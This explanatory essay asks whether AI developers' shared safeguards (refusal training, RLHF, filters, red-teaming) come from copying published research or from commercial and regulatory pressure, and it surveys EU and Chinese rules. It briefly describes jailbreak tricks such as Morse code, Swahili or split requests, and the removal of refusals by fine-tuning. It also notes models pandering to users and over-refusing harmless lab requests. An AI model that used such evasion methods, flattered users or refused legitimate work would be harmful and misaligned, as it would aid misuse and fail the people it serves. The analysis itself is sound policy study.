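# Commercial and regulatory pressure as a cause of shared AI safety practices

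## The safety practices developers share, and two explanations for them

Companies that build AI chatbots use much the same safety practices. They train their models to turn down certain requests, run separate programs that screen what users type and what the model answers, and attack their own systems before release to find weaknesses. There are two main explanations for this similarity. One is that some developers published their safety methods and the others copied them. The other is that commercial and regulatory pressure (bad press, nervous business customers, app stores, law) would have led every developer to the same practices even if nobody had published anything. Which explanation is right affects how much good it does to publish safety research and how much harm it does to keep it secret.

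### How the safeguards work

A developer first trains a language model to predict text across an enormous collection of documents. The resulting model has broad capabilities but no built-in safety protocols, according to *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers. A user who asks such a model for a bomb recipe may well get one.

Refusal training changes the model itself so that it declines certain kinds of requests. In the simplest version, the developer collects example conversations in which a dangerous question gets a polite refusal, and trains the model to imitate them. Developers typically combine this with a method that relies on ratings.

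The best-known method of that sort is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model produces different answers to the same question, people pick the ones they prefer, and the developer turns those preferences into a score and adjusts the model to score higher. If raters prefer a refusal over instructions for making a bomb, the model refuses more often. Raters also reward clear and useful answers, so RLHF improves the product as well as its safety. The raters' weaknesses also affect the model, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists pandering to the user among the results. In a newer variant, an AI system rates the answers using written principles.

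A content filter is a separate program, often a smaller model, that checks prompts or answers and blocks some of them without changing the main model. The simplest kind is a second language model instructed to reply yes or no when asked whether a text is harmful. The Frontier Model Forum reports that even this can be quite accurate. Developers with a lot of traffic may prefer to train a dedicated filter, which costs less to run and adds less delay.

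Red-teaming means trying to make a system produce harmful output in order to find and fix its weaknesses. Much of it involves inventing jailbreaks, prompts that get round the safeguards. *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes tricks such as putting the request in Morse code or Swahili, or splitting it into several innocent-looking questions. Many current models resist most of these, but people keep finding new ones.

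### One request, followed through

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model the company released in September 2026, describes a chatbot with all three safeguards. The description is detailed enough to trace a request, such as one for help scaling up the production of a toxin, from start to finish.

The first obstacle is that OpenAI trained Astra to refuse requests of this kind, even when the user disguises them. When OpenAI tested the model without its production filters on a fixed set of jailbreak prompts about high-risk biology, it refused 97.3 percent of them. Suppose our user has found one of the other 2.7 percent, and the model begins to write an answer.

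In higher-risk uses, classifiers monitor the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to each word. If they detect a pattern that tends to precede harmful text, the system stops sending words to the user while a separate check examines the content and either blocks the answer or lets it continue. Every conversation also passes through a two-stage filter. A fast classifier picks out anything that touches on biology, chemistry or hacking. A second model, which OpenAI trained to reason about safety, then compares the answer with a list of threats and blocks it if it falls into a high-risk category, as help with the toxin would. If someone keeps trying, OpenAI can review the account later and suspend it. It described this slower safeguard as offline detection in *Path to Astra* (2026), a post published two days before the system card.

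OpenAI trains the biological refusals separately from the filters so that the two are less likely to fail on the same prompts. If each layer missed a hypothetical 3 percent of attacks and the misses were unrelated, only about 9 attacks in 10,000 (0.03 × 0.03) would get past both. If both layers missed the same 3 percent, the second would add nothing. Real systems probably fall somewhere in between, because attackers can design a prompt to beat each layer in turn, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues noted in *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025).

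Users never see the red-teaming, most of which took place before release. OpenAI replayed old jailbreaks against Astra, varied them, and ran automated searches for new ones. One measured portion of this work took an estimated 200,000 hours of computing on graphics chips. The searches found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help with hacking, and OpenAI added protections against them. Four outside firms also attacked the system and could see which layer had blocked each attempt. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria.

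SecureBio, an outside biosecurity group, found that the protected version of Astra refused 82.9 percent of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2 percent for the previous model. But it allowed only 95.3 percent of harmless requests, down from 99 percent. A biologist who can't get help with ordinary lab work may switch to another developer, so customers can push a developer to loosen safeguards as well as to adopt them.

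### Frameworks, and models that anyone can download

A developer's individual safeguards fall under its safety framework, a published protocol for testing models for severe risks and acting on the results. These frameworks usually take an if-then form. For example, if tests indicate that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, the developer delays release until stronger protections are in place. The evaluation group METR introduced the idea in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with such a framework and describes the usual parts, including thresholds of dangerous capability, security against theft of the model, safeguards for release, and conditions under which the company would stop.

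Most of this assumes that the developer runs the model on its own computers. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters, run them and alter them. The filter is a separate program, so whoever downloads the model can leave it out. The effects of refusal training remain in the downloaded parameters, but they can be fairly easy to remove. The Frontier Model Forum cites research in which a few dozen harmful examples were sometimes enough to undo the training.

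### Practice and technique

Distinguishing practices from techniques helps when comparing developers. A practice is something a developer does for safety, such as refusing requests for weapon instructions, and a technique is the method it uses to do so, such as training on human preference ratings.

Take two imaginary developers, both determined to keep toxin recipes away from the public. One trains its model to refuse and runs no filter. The other leaves its model perfectly willing to answer, and puts a filter on the output that replaces the recipe with a standard apology. A user who asks either chatbot for the recipe gets turned down, and could hardly tell the difference. The two share a practice and have no technique in common. (The difference would show up quickly if both released their parameters, since the second model would then hand out recipes to anybody who ran it without the filter.)

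Developers often use both trained refusal and output classifiers. Magic, a company that builds coding models, lists them as two separate measures in its safety policy, which *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* excerpts. Developers also build their filters differently. Google's ShieldGemma is a set of models of several sizes that predict which type of harm a text contains. Meta's Llama Guard lets whoever deploys it customise the harm categories. Anthropic trained its Constitutional Classifiers on synthetic examples generated from a written list of what is and isn't allowed.

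Safety frameworks mostly name practices, such as refusal and the monitoring of inputs and outputs, without specifying how the developer will carry them out, as the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) observes. Two companies could therefore publish nearly identical frameworks but implement their safeguards quite differently. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) checked what open-weight developers report about their technical safeguards and found the documentation sparse for many of them. A safeguard missing from the documentation might not exist, or it might exist but be unreported.

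Convergence can mean that developers are becoming alike in their practices, their techniques, or both, and shared practices may have a different cause from shared techniques.

### The two explanations

The publication explanation is that developers converge because they read and copy published safety methods. Making a method like RLHF work takes skilled people and a lot of trial and error, and a rival who reads the paper can skip much of that. Open-source groups also release datasets, code and full training recipes. According to Bengio and colleagues, companies that keep their models closed and developers of open-weight models adopt techniques from each other. On this view, developers would be less alike today if the papers had never appeared. Some would have found different or worse methods, and some might not have tried.

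The pressure explanation is that customers, platforms, public reaction and law cause practices to converge whether or not developers publish their methods. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) supply much of the reasoning for this in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, although they were studying which kinds of safety research companies would pursue. They could not rely on papers alone because companies leave some of their work unpublished, so they also considered three incentives: reputation, regulation, and whether the research also makes the product more useful. They left out the values of founders and staff, partly because it was unclear how those values would affect a company's choice of research.

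The outside pressure for safeguards in general can be divided into four sources. The most obvious is brand risk, because a chatbot that produces something vile can embarrass its maker around the world, as happened to xAI when people used its chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of real people. The second is business customers, who put the model into their own products and don't want to answer for what it writes. The third is the rules that app stores and cloud hosts set for the software they carry. The fourth is law, including the EU AI Act, which places duties on the makers of general-purpose AI models (models that can do many different tasks and fit into many products). On this view, developers would end up with refusals and filters even without safety papers, because they all face much the same outside pressures.

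Both explanations can be true of a single safeguard. A bank might insist on a filter, and the developer might then take the design from a paper. The two sides disagree about what developers would have done if the paper had not existed.

Developers can become alike in at least two other ways, both of which make the question harder to settle. First, people change jobs. An engineer who built filters at one company can build them at the next without either company publishing anything, and from outside the result would look like copying from papers or a common response to pressure. Second, models share faults. They all come out of the first stage of training without safeguards. OpenAI calls jailbreaks an "endemic issue for AI models" and expects that any model of this type will have some jailbreaks that can unlock many kinds of forbidden request. Engineers who face the same defect may well arrive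 at the same fix independently.

### Why the answer matters

Delaney and colleagues mention several drawbacks to publishing safety methods. If a method also makes models more capable, publishing it helps competitors. Attackers can study the defence they need to beat, foreign governments can read it too, and writing papers takes time. The usual argument for publishing anyway is that other developers will adopt the method and the public will be safer. If pressure would have led those developers to the same methods regardless, publication achieves less than its advocates say, and a company that doesn't publish does less damage than they fear.

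If other developers would not have found a safety method on their own, keeping it secret does more harm than it seems to. The company that withholds the method still has it, so the harm falls on users of other companies' products and on people injured by the misuse of those products. This harm is easy to overlook because it doesn't appear in that company's accounts.

The truth could also lie between these cases. Without publication, developers might still adopt the same safeguards, but two years later, and two years with weaker safeguards is a real loss. Or pressure might ensure that every developer has a filter, but not that the filter works well. It is much easier for a customer to check that a chatbot refuses an obvious request than to check that it withstands a determined attacker. Publication would then matter mainly for the quality of the filters.

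The evidence is indirect because nobody can rerun the past decade without the papers. Theories of how organisations behave predict when common pressure makes them alike. The texts of laws, app-store rules and business contracts record what outsiders demanded, and their dates can be compared with the dates on which developers acted. Some developers changed their safeguards after a scandal or an official warning, so their practices before and after can be compared. Others face unusually weak pressure, or pressure of a different kind, and may or may not behave differently as a result. The history of the techniques is also evidence, as is what people who worked at these companies have said about why the companies adopted them.

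## Theory: why pressure would make developers alike, and how to tell it from copying

Sociologists have long asked why organisations in the same line of business become alike. The best-known answer comes from DiMaggio and Powell, in *The Iron Cage Revisited* (2000), a reprint of their 1983 article. They argued that once a set of organisations has become a recognisable field, each one's reasonable attempts to change itself make them all more alike. They described three processes that cause this, which they called coercive, mimetic and normative.

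### Three ways organisations grow alike

Coercive pressure is formal or informal pressure on an organisation from other organisations it depends on, according to a definition by DiMaggio and Powell quoted by CPCRN, an American network of cancer-prevention researchers. For an AI developer, these organisations include regulators, app stores and business customers. They can push a developer to adopt a safety practice even if it has not read a safety paper.

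Mimetic change is imitation under uncertainty. Nobody knows exactly how often a chatbot should refuse requests, so a developer may copy what the market leader seems to be doing. It can do this even if the leader has not published a paper on its policy, since anyone can type a hundred dubious questions into a rival's chatbot and note which ones it refuses.

Normative change comes from professions. People who trained in the same departments and move between the same employers bring a shared idea of competent work with them. An engineer who has always red-teamed models before release will probably find it odd to work somewhere that doesn't.

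One organisation can be subject to all three processes at once. *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity* (Harrison, 2024) retells the two sociologists' example of WNET, a public television station in New York. WNET depended partly on government money, which the Reagan administration had cut, so it had good reason not to upset its critics in Washington. Staff in its field moved between employers, and worried managers copied their competitors. Consultants then recommended a more top-down structure, and the station came to look like other broadcasters. Someone who saw only the new structure could not have told which process had produced it.

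Only the coercive process is the pressure explanation in pure form. The other two involve learning from others, though not necessarily from anything published.

DiMaggio and Powell also proposed conditions that make organisations grow more alike, including dependence on a few suppliers of resources, unclear goals, uncertain technology and a strong profession. AI developers seem to meet all of these. They reach many of their users through a handful of app stores and cloud hosts, they disagree about what counts as safe enough, and they hire from the same small pool of researchers. The theory therefore gives good reason to expect AI developers to become similar, but it helps much less in working out why. Across many empirical studies of other kinds of organisation, support for imitation is strong, while results for coercive and normative pressure are mixed. This is a mild reason to doubt that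 pressure fully explains the similarities among AI developers.

Organisations can also look more alike than they are. *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, a review of this literature, describes how they sometimes adopt a formal structure and carry on with their work much as before. A developer could do this by publishing a safety framework to satisfy its critics without changing how it tests models. The sociologist Beckert (2010) criticised the theory's emphasis on growing similarity as one-sided, because organisations also become less alike. For example, if every large developer becomes cautious, a small one may find customers by selling a chatbot that refuses less.

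### What the market rewards

Economists have a more specific account of coercive pressure, which starts from product safety in general. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, applied it to AI when all three worked at OpenAI. Suppose that buyers can find out how safe a product is, either before its release or by watching what goes wrong afterwards, and that they prefer the safer one. They will then avoid the dangerous product or pay less for it. Its maker also loses reputation, and may face lawsuits and burdensome new rules. A company that expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for years has reason to take all of this into account, even if it cares only about profit. (The three authors did not think companies were really like that. They assumed it in order to study the worst case.)

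The account depends on buyers knowing how safe a product is. Airline passengers can't inspect a plane's software, and Askell and colleagues expected customers to have the same trouble judging complex AI models. The developer may not know how safe its system is either. If the developer overestimates that safety, it will spend too little on safety even when customers would have paid for more.

Harm to people who never bought the product is a separate problem. In 2018 Volkswagen recalled more than 8,000 vehicles over a possible brake fault that endangered pedestrians as well as drivers. When a court buys software to predict which defendants will reoffend, the software's biases hurt defendants, who had no say in the purchase. Other harms, such as a general loss of trust in what people read online, are so diffuse that nobody can attribute them to one company. A company also can't lose more than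 it owns, so it may give too little weight to the worst disasters.

Fake sexual images have the same problem. The person in the image usually isn't the customer who made it, so she can't punish the developer by cancelling a subscription. Public anger can partly make up for this, as it did with Grok, but only when the harm is easy to see and the product easy to name, so a slow decline in trust in photographs doesn't provoke it.

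If pressure is what makes developers alike, they should be most alike in their safeguards against visible, embarrassing harms that people can trace to one company. Their safeguards against slow or diffuse harms should vary more, or be uniformly weak.

Competition can also make developers alike by leaving them all with weak safeguards. If several companies are racing to release the same kind of system and one shortens its testing to get ahead, the others have a reason to shorten theirs. They may finish in roughly the same order as they would have otherwise, but with more dangerous products. Askell and colleagues noted that this argument assumes an advantage in being first, which doesn't always exist, since latecomers can learn from the leader's mistakes. They also asked why drug companies, which gain a lot from reaching the market early, don't race to the bottom on safety. Their most plausible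 answer was that regulation, liability and market forces already make companies in established industries pay for more of the damage that unsafe products do.

### When the customer is another business

A developer that sells to other businesses may never deal directly with the people its AI model offends. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) built a mathematical model of this situation, with one AI developer supplying several competing firms. In the running example, travel agencies use a chatbot for customer service, and an agency suffers if the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Tsoy's main version of the mathematical model assumes that the developer bears no direct loss of reputation and no liability.

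Even so, the developer gains from safety. A safer chatbot is worth more to the agencies, so the developer can negotiate a higher fee. The cost to an agency of serving each customer is

cost = *a* + *b* / *n*<sup>β</sup>

where *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained chatbot, *b* sets the size of the penalty for imperfect training, *n* is the effective amount of safety training data, and β measures how easily the chatbot learns from it. The penalty shrinks as *n* grows, but more and more slowly. If β were 0.5, the developer would need four times as much data to halve the penalty, and sixteen times as much to halve it again.

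The developer pays for its share of this data but gets only part of the benefit. Suppose, with invented figures, that another $1 million of safety training would save the agencies $1.5 million, and that bargaining lets the developer recover half of the saving in fees. The developer would spend $1 million to earn $750,000, so it doesn't do the training, even though the industry as a whole would gain. This is roughly why Tsoy finds that the developer may invest too little. The agencies generally invest more than would maximise the industry's total profit, because they compete with each other. A legal minimum raises safety in the model, but a strict one also cuts profits and might drive the developer out of the market.

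The model covers ordinary errors that more training data would reduce, but not catastrophes. It is theoretical and includes no measurements of real contracts. But it does show that pressure can reach a developer whose own brand is never at risk, although some of that pressure is lost before it reaches the developer.

### Which research the incentives favoured in 2024

Delaney and colleagues compared incentives of this kind with what companies were studying. They collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and sorted each into a research area. They then judged how much reputation, regulation and usefulness would encourage a company to work on each area. The table summarizes their judgements.

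| Research area | Papers | Reputation | Regulation | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback (RLHF and its successors) | 31 (39%) | Fewer offensive answers | Fewer answers that rules may prohibit | Large: much more helpful models |
| Mechanistic interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) | 19 (24%) | Weak with customers, good for hiring | Mixed: may help with compliance, may also bring rules sooner | Indirect, possibly significant |
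| Robustness (coping with unusual or hostile inputs) | 10 (13%) | Fewer public malfunctions | Strict proof likely in fields such as surgery | Opens up higher-stakes uses |
| Safety evaluations | 9 (11%) | Supports claims of safety | Governments increasingly ask for them | Some lessons for building better models |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 (4%) | Small for now | Hard to regulate directly | May make models less useful |
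| Honest AI | 3 (4%) | Builds trust | Strict rules unlikely soon | Large |
| Safety by design (alternatives to today's kind of model) | 2 (3%) | Little public attention | Too speculative to require | Unlikely in the near term |
| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge) | 2 (3%) | Avoids embarrassing leaks | Helps with privacy law | Little |
| Model organisms (small models made to misbehave for study) | 1 (1%) | Could backfire | Could invite rules and liability | Little |
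| Multi-agent safety | 0 | Blame is hard to assign | Hard to write rules for | Valuable as agents spread |
| Control (containing a model that may be working against its developer) | 0 | Mainly among experts | No known rules | Only by allowing wider use |

The top row fits the pressure explanation well. Work on human feedback has benefits in all three columns and accounts for almost two fifths of the papers. Model organisms have benefits in none and account for a single paper. The areas between these two fit less well. Interpretability has the second-most papers, although it does little for a company's standing with customers. Most of those papers came from Anthropic, and Delaney and colleagues suggested that the company's values and history might explain them better than general corporate incentives. Honest AI would be very useful commercially but had only three papers.

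A more basic problem with these numbers is that they measure what companies published, which may differ from what they use. A company may never adopt a method it has published, and it may keep other methods private. Robustness work may be especially likely to stay private. The search also missed some relevant work. DeepMind had built Melting Pot, a set of tests for how AI agents behave together, but the title contained none of the search terms, so the count for multi-agent safety was zero. The same people judged the incentives and counted the papers, so the match between the two is weaker evidence than it would be if they had written down their judgements before counting.

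They predicted that companies would do somewhat more on control, honesty, power-seeking and unlearning, and would continue to neglect safety by design, multi-agent safety and model organisms (except at Anthropic). All of this describes incentives in mid-2024, a year before the EU published its Code of Practice for general-purpose models.

### A worked example

The incentives described so far affect how much a safeguard is worth to a developer, while publication mostly affects its cost. An example with invented figures shows how value and cost combine.

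Suppose a developer adopts a safeguard whenever the expected loss it avoids exceeds its cost. The safeguard cuts the chance of a scandal by 10 percentage points, so it is worth a tenth of the scandal's cost. Working out the method from scratch costs $30 million, while following a published recipe costs $5 million.

| Cost of a scandal | Expected loss avoided | Unpublished method ($30 million) | Published method ($5 million) |
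|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $2 million | Not adopted | Not adopted |
| $200 million | $20 million | Not adopted | Adopted |
| $400 million | $40 million | Adopted | Adopted |

When a scandal would cost little, the developer doesn't build the safeguard, with or without the published recipe. When a scandal would cost $400 million, pressure is enough on its own. The recipe saves the developer $25 million, but it would have built the safeguard anyway. When a scandal would cost $200 million, the developer builds the safeguard only because it has both the recipe and the extra pressure. Without the recipe, the safeguard would cost more than it is worth, and without the extra pressure, it would be too expensive even with the recipe.

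Publication alone can also lead a developer to adopt a safeguard if it lowers the cost enough. Suppose someone releases a free filter that costs $1 million to install. A developer that would lose $20 million in a scandal now adopts it, because the filter prevents an expected loss of $2 million. If the possible loss then rises to $400 million, the low cost and the larger loss are each sufficient reason to keep the filter, so removing either one would not change the developer's decision.

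In the $200 million case, there is no good way to divide the credit between pressure and publication by percentage. Removing either the pressure or the paper removes the safeguard, so each seems to deserve all the credit, for a total of 200 percent. For the developer with two sufficient reasons, the same test gives each cause no credit, because removing either one leaves the safeguard in place. Dividing the credit by order of arrival works no better, because whichever came last looks decisive, whether it was the paper or the scandal.

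The paper's influence is better measured by how many developers would have acted differently without it. In the example, a developer with the $5 million recipe adopts the safeguard if a scandal would cost it more than $50 million. Without the recipe, the threshold is $300 million. Publication changes the decision only for developers that would lose between $50 million and $300 million. If most of the industry would lose more than that, the pressure explanation is nearly right. If most developers fall within that range, both the papers and the pressure mattered a great deal.

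Real cases are more complicated in at least two ways. Some techniques also improve the product, which lowers their net cost, perhaps below zero. RLHF is an example, and people still disagree about whether developers would have adopted it without pressure. Pressure and publication also reinforce each other. Once a method is public, a regulator or a large customer can ask why a developer isn't using it, and a scandal gives companies a reason to fund research that leads to new papers.

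### Galton's problem

Nobody can look up the real values of these figures, so researchers have to infer them from what developers did. Anthropologists faced the same difficulty in 1888, when Edward Tylor presented data on marriage and descent in 350 cultures. He read the patterns as evidence that societies pass through the same stages as they grow more complex. Francis Galton objected that cultures can also be alike because they borrowed from one another or descended from a common ancestor. Unless Tylor could rule that out, he couldn't treat each culture as a separate piece of evidence. This is still called Galton's problem.

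It is especially hard to tell why AI developers have similar practices. They can borrow from each other by reading papers and trying products. Some have shared origins, since several of Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. They may also respond independently to similar conditions, as the pressure explanation proposes. METR counted twelve companies with safety frameworks, but if eleven of them had adapted the first one's framework, the count would be closer to one independent observation of the effect of pressure than to twelve.

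Statisticians have a rule of thumb for this. If *N* cases fall into clusters of *m*, and *r* measures how alike the members of a cluster are (from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical), then the cases carry about as much information as

*N* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

independent ones. Suppose the twelve companies formed three clusters of four, with *r* at 0.5. They would be worth 12 / 2.5, or about five independent cases. Both the clusters and the 0.5 are made up, and in reality it would be hard to say who belongs in which cluster.

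Anthropologists dealt with the problem partly by choosing societies that had had little contact with each other, and their standard sample contains 186 of them. No such sample of AI developers exists, because they can all read the same public papers, so the evidence has to come from how and when each company adopted its safeguards.

### Six things to look for

Timing can help distinguish copying from pressure. Developers who copy should adopt a safeguard after somebody publishes a workable version of it, while those responding to pressure should adopt it after a scandal, a customer's demand or a new law, even if the method was published years earlier. The $200 million case shows the limits of this test, because whichever cause arrives last will look like the only one. Companies also prepare for laws before they take effect, so a safeguard that appears a few months before a deadline may still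 be a response to the law.

Checking whether developers share techniques or only practices also helps to distinguish pressure from copying. A bank can insist that a chatbot must not insult its customers, but will rarely care how the developer achieves this. Pressure should therefore produce similar behaviour by different methods, while copying should produce similar methods. Matching methods don't prove copying, since engineers with the same problem may find the same best solution. Shared arbitrary details are stronger evidence. If two filters divide harmful content into the same oddly worded categories, or make the same unnecessary mistake, their makers probably didn't work independently.

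Who adopts a practice first can also help distinguish pressure from copying. If pressure matters more, the early adopters should be the companies with the most to lose, such as those with famous brands, nervous business customers or products in strictly regulated markets. In the worked example, developers with more than $300 million at risk don't wait for the paper, and those with less do. If copying matters more, the early adopters should be the companies best able to understand and use new research, whatever their exposure. These are often the same companies, because a large developer tends to have both a valuable brand and a large research staff. The informative cases are therefore the unusual ones, such as an exposed company with few researchers or a strong laboratory with hardly any customers.

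A single company that sells different versions of its product in different markets can provide a cleaner comparison, because its engineers have read the same papers whichever version they work on. If the version for schools refuses more than the version for programmers, or the version for a strict country has a filter that the version for a lax country lacks, ignorance of the method can't explain the difference. Finding no difference is harder to interpret, because maintaining one version that satisfies the strictest market may be cheaper than maintaining several.

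Pressure can also ease, as when a legislature repeals a law, a big customer leaves, or journalists lose interest. The published methods remain available, so if developers then drop a safeguard, the pressure was probably keeping it in place. If they keep it, they may still have adopted it because of pressure, since most of its cost may lie in building it. Suppose the developer in the example has already spent its $30 million and now pays $1 million a year for upkeep. Even if the possible loss falls back to $20 million, the safeguard avoids an expected loss of $2 million a year (treating the risk as annual), so the developer keeps it.

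If several developers adopt a practice soon after a paper describes it, and no customer, platform or law demands it, pressure explains little and copying or shared professional standards become much more likely. For this test to be fair, the practice must also work and be something developers can afford. *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two practices with very different uptake. Almost all developers of leading models use adversarial training, in which they collect attacks that work and train the model to resist them, while methods that would prove mathematically that a model is safe have seen little use in products. The proofs don't yet work on large models, so copying could not have spread them either. The difference is therefore weak evidence for pressure, even though successful attacks embarrass companies and hardly any customer asks for a proof.

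## What laws require, and whether they lead or follow company practice

Laws are easier to date than customer complaints, so timing can help show whether a law caused a practice. If developers had been red-teaming for years before a law required it, the law may have kept them doing it or led the remaining developers to start, but it can't explain how the practice began.

Rules in the EU, China and the United States matter most because nearly all the leading developers are based or sell in at least one of them. These rules differ widely in how precisely they specify refusals, filters and testing.

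### The EU's AI Act

Every developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU has some basic duties, mostly paperwork. Under the current text in the European Commission's *Article 53*, the developer must document how it trained and tested the model and tell businesses that build on the model what it can and can't do. It must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The article does not require the developer to make the model refuse any requests. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless their model poses what the AI Act calls systemic risk.

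That category covers the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model belongs to it if training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, a threshold that only a handful of models passed when the law was adopted. *Article 55* also requires developers of models in this category to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. Developers must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and tampering.

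Of the three familiar safeguards, Article 55 mentions only red-teaming, under the name "adversarial testing." A developer has to reduce the risks it finds, but it could do so with refusals, filters, or something else that works.

Under *Annex XI*, developers of these models must also describe in some detail, as part of their documentation, any red-teaming and any changes to the model through alignment or fine-tuning (further training that adjusts its behaviour). Developers give this description to regulators on request, and regulators must keep trade secrets confidential. Regulators can therefore learn how several competing developers protect their models, even where none of them has published its methods. They could use that knowledge to ask harder questions of the developer with the weakest protection, although they couldn't share a rival's confidential methods with it.

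### The Code of Practice

The Act does not specify how a developer should reduce systemic risk. The Code of Practice of July 2025 sets out one method, and a developer that follows it has a recognised way to show that it meets its duties. A developer that chooses another method has to convince the Commission that its measures are adequate.

*Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) summarises what a developer should do under the safety chapter. Before release, the developer writes a safety framework, tests the model with methods such as adversarial testing, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the developer must add protections, restrict the model or withhold it. These protections can include filtering the training data, monitoring inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse, and releasing it in stages. They must withstand attack and suit the way the developer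 distributes the model, so a filter that anyone downloading the model can leave out would do little to meet this requirement.

The developer then reports all this to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The report describes the kinds of request the model refuses and the limits of each protection, and includes five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If the developer used no outside evaluator, it must explain why. After release, the developer must also give enough independent evaluators free access to the model, including versions with most of the safety constraints removed.

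Refusal training and monitoring appear in the Code only as examples, and the Code sets no minimum refusal rate. A signatory could in principle do without refusal training, but it would have to explain the omission to officials who have the list of examples, and may find it easier to do what other developers do. The Code therefore puts strong pressure on developers to adopt the same practices and weaker pressure to use the same techniques.

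Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral all signed the Code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta declined, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. Comparing Meta with the signatories would not reveal much about the law's effect, because Article 55 applies to Meta as well.

### Enforcement since August 2026

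The duties for new models began on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine their developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

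The maximum fine is 3 percent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million. If a safeguard cut the chance of that fine by 10 percentage points, it would be worth €60 million to the company, not counting any benefit to its reputation. For a start-up with a turnover of €50 million, 3 percent is only €1.5 million, so the €15 million limit applies, which is almost a third of its turnover. Regulators would probably fine a small company much less than the maximum, but a cautious lawyer might not want to rely on that.

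The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026). Developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about Article 55. The office also opened a complaints channel for companies that build on other developers' models, so a customer whose supplier doesn't resolve a problem can now take it to a regulator.

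Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, described the safety questions sent to AI developers in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026). They covered protection against model theft, access for outside evaluators, the handling of outside safety recommendations, and how companies monitor a model's use after release. The topics she listed did not include how often a model should refuse. She didn't say which developers had received the questions. Separately, the Commission asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

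In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail about recent safety incidents, including how they had changed their practices in response. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also summarised an open letter to EU leaders from three civil society groups. The groups complained that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and called for officials who can check those claims. They also wanted the Commission to be ready to move from questions to evaluations, withdrawals and fines.

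These legal requirements came too late to explain why developers had similar safeguards in 2023 or 2024. The prospect of them might have influenced developers, but that claim is weaker and harder to test.

### The ban on sexual images of real people

A second EU rule bears much more directly on how safeguards work. In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act to ban systems that make realistic sexual or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, and companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026). Lawmakers passed the ban after the scandal over Grok's images, which had also led the British regulator Ofcom to investigate the social network X.

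The amendment, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers apps made for the purpose, such as "nudifiers" that undress people in photographs. It covers a general image generator too if it can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images without much technical tinkering and its maker hasn't taken "reasonable and adequate" measures to prevent this. The maker must also respond when people report misuse. Users who make the images break the law as well, but that doesn't relieve the maker of its own duty.

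The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that help courts interpret an EU law, list suitable measures such as cleaning the training data, refusal training, guardrails on prompts, content filters and the detection of abusive accounts. The measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or make them sufficiently unlikely. OpenAI describes nearly the same set of safeguards for Astra, applied to a different harm.

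That test depends on what other developers do. A company can't find out what the state of the art is by reading the regulation. It has to read papers and system cards, study its competitors' products or hire people who have built such filters. Once one developer publishes a better filter, a rival that keeps a worse one runs a legal risk it didn't have before. Legal pressure and publication work together here, and it would be a mistake to put the resulting similarity down to either alone. (A developer also has a small new reason to keep its best filter secret, since publishing it could raise the standard for everyone, including itself.)

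### China's refusal thresholds

China's rules go furthest in specifying how a chatbot should behave. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in China. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and prevent output such as calls to overthrow the state, ethnic hatred, violence, obscenity and false information. If a provider finds illegal content, it must stop the system from generating it, remove it, retrain the model or take similar steps, and report it. A service that could influence public opinion also needs a security assessment and must register its algorithm with the authorities.

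The measures don't define how reliable a refusal must be, so providers use the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. Its main thresholds come from TC260-003, a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024. A provider prepares three banks of questions and tests the model on them.

| Question bank | Minimum size | What it covers | Required result |
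|---|---|---|---|
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 17 risks, mostly political content and discrimination | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | China's political system, history, culture and ethnic groups, and personal topics such as health and gender | At most 5% refused |
| General test of generated content | 2,000 | All 31 risks in the standard | At least 90% of answers acceptable |

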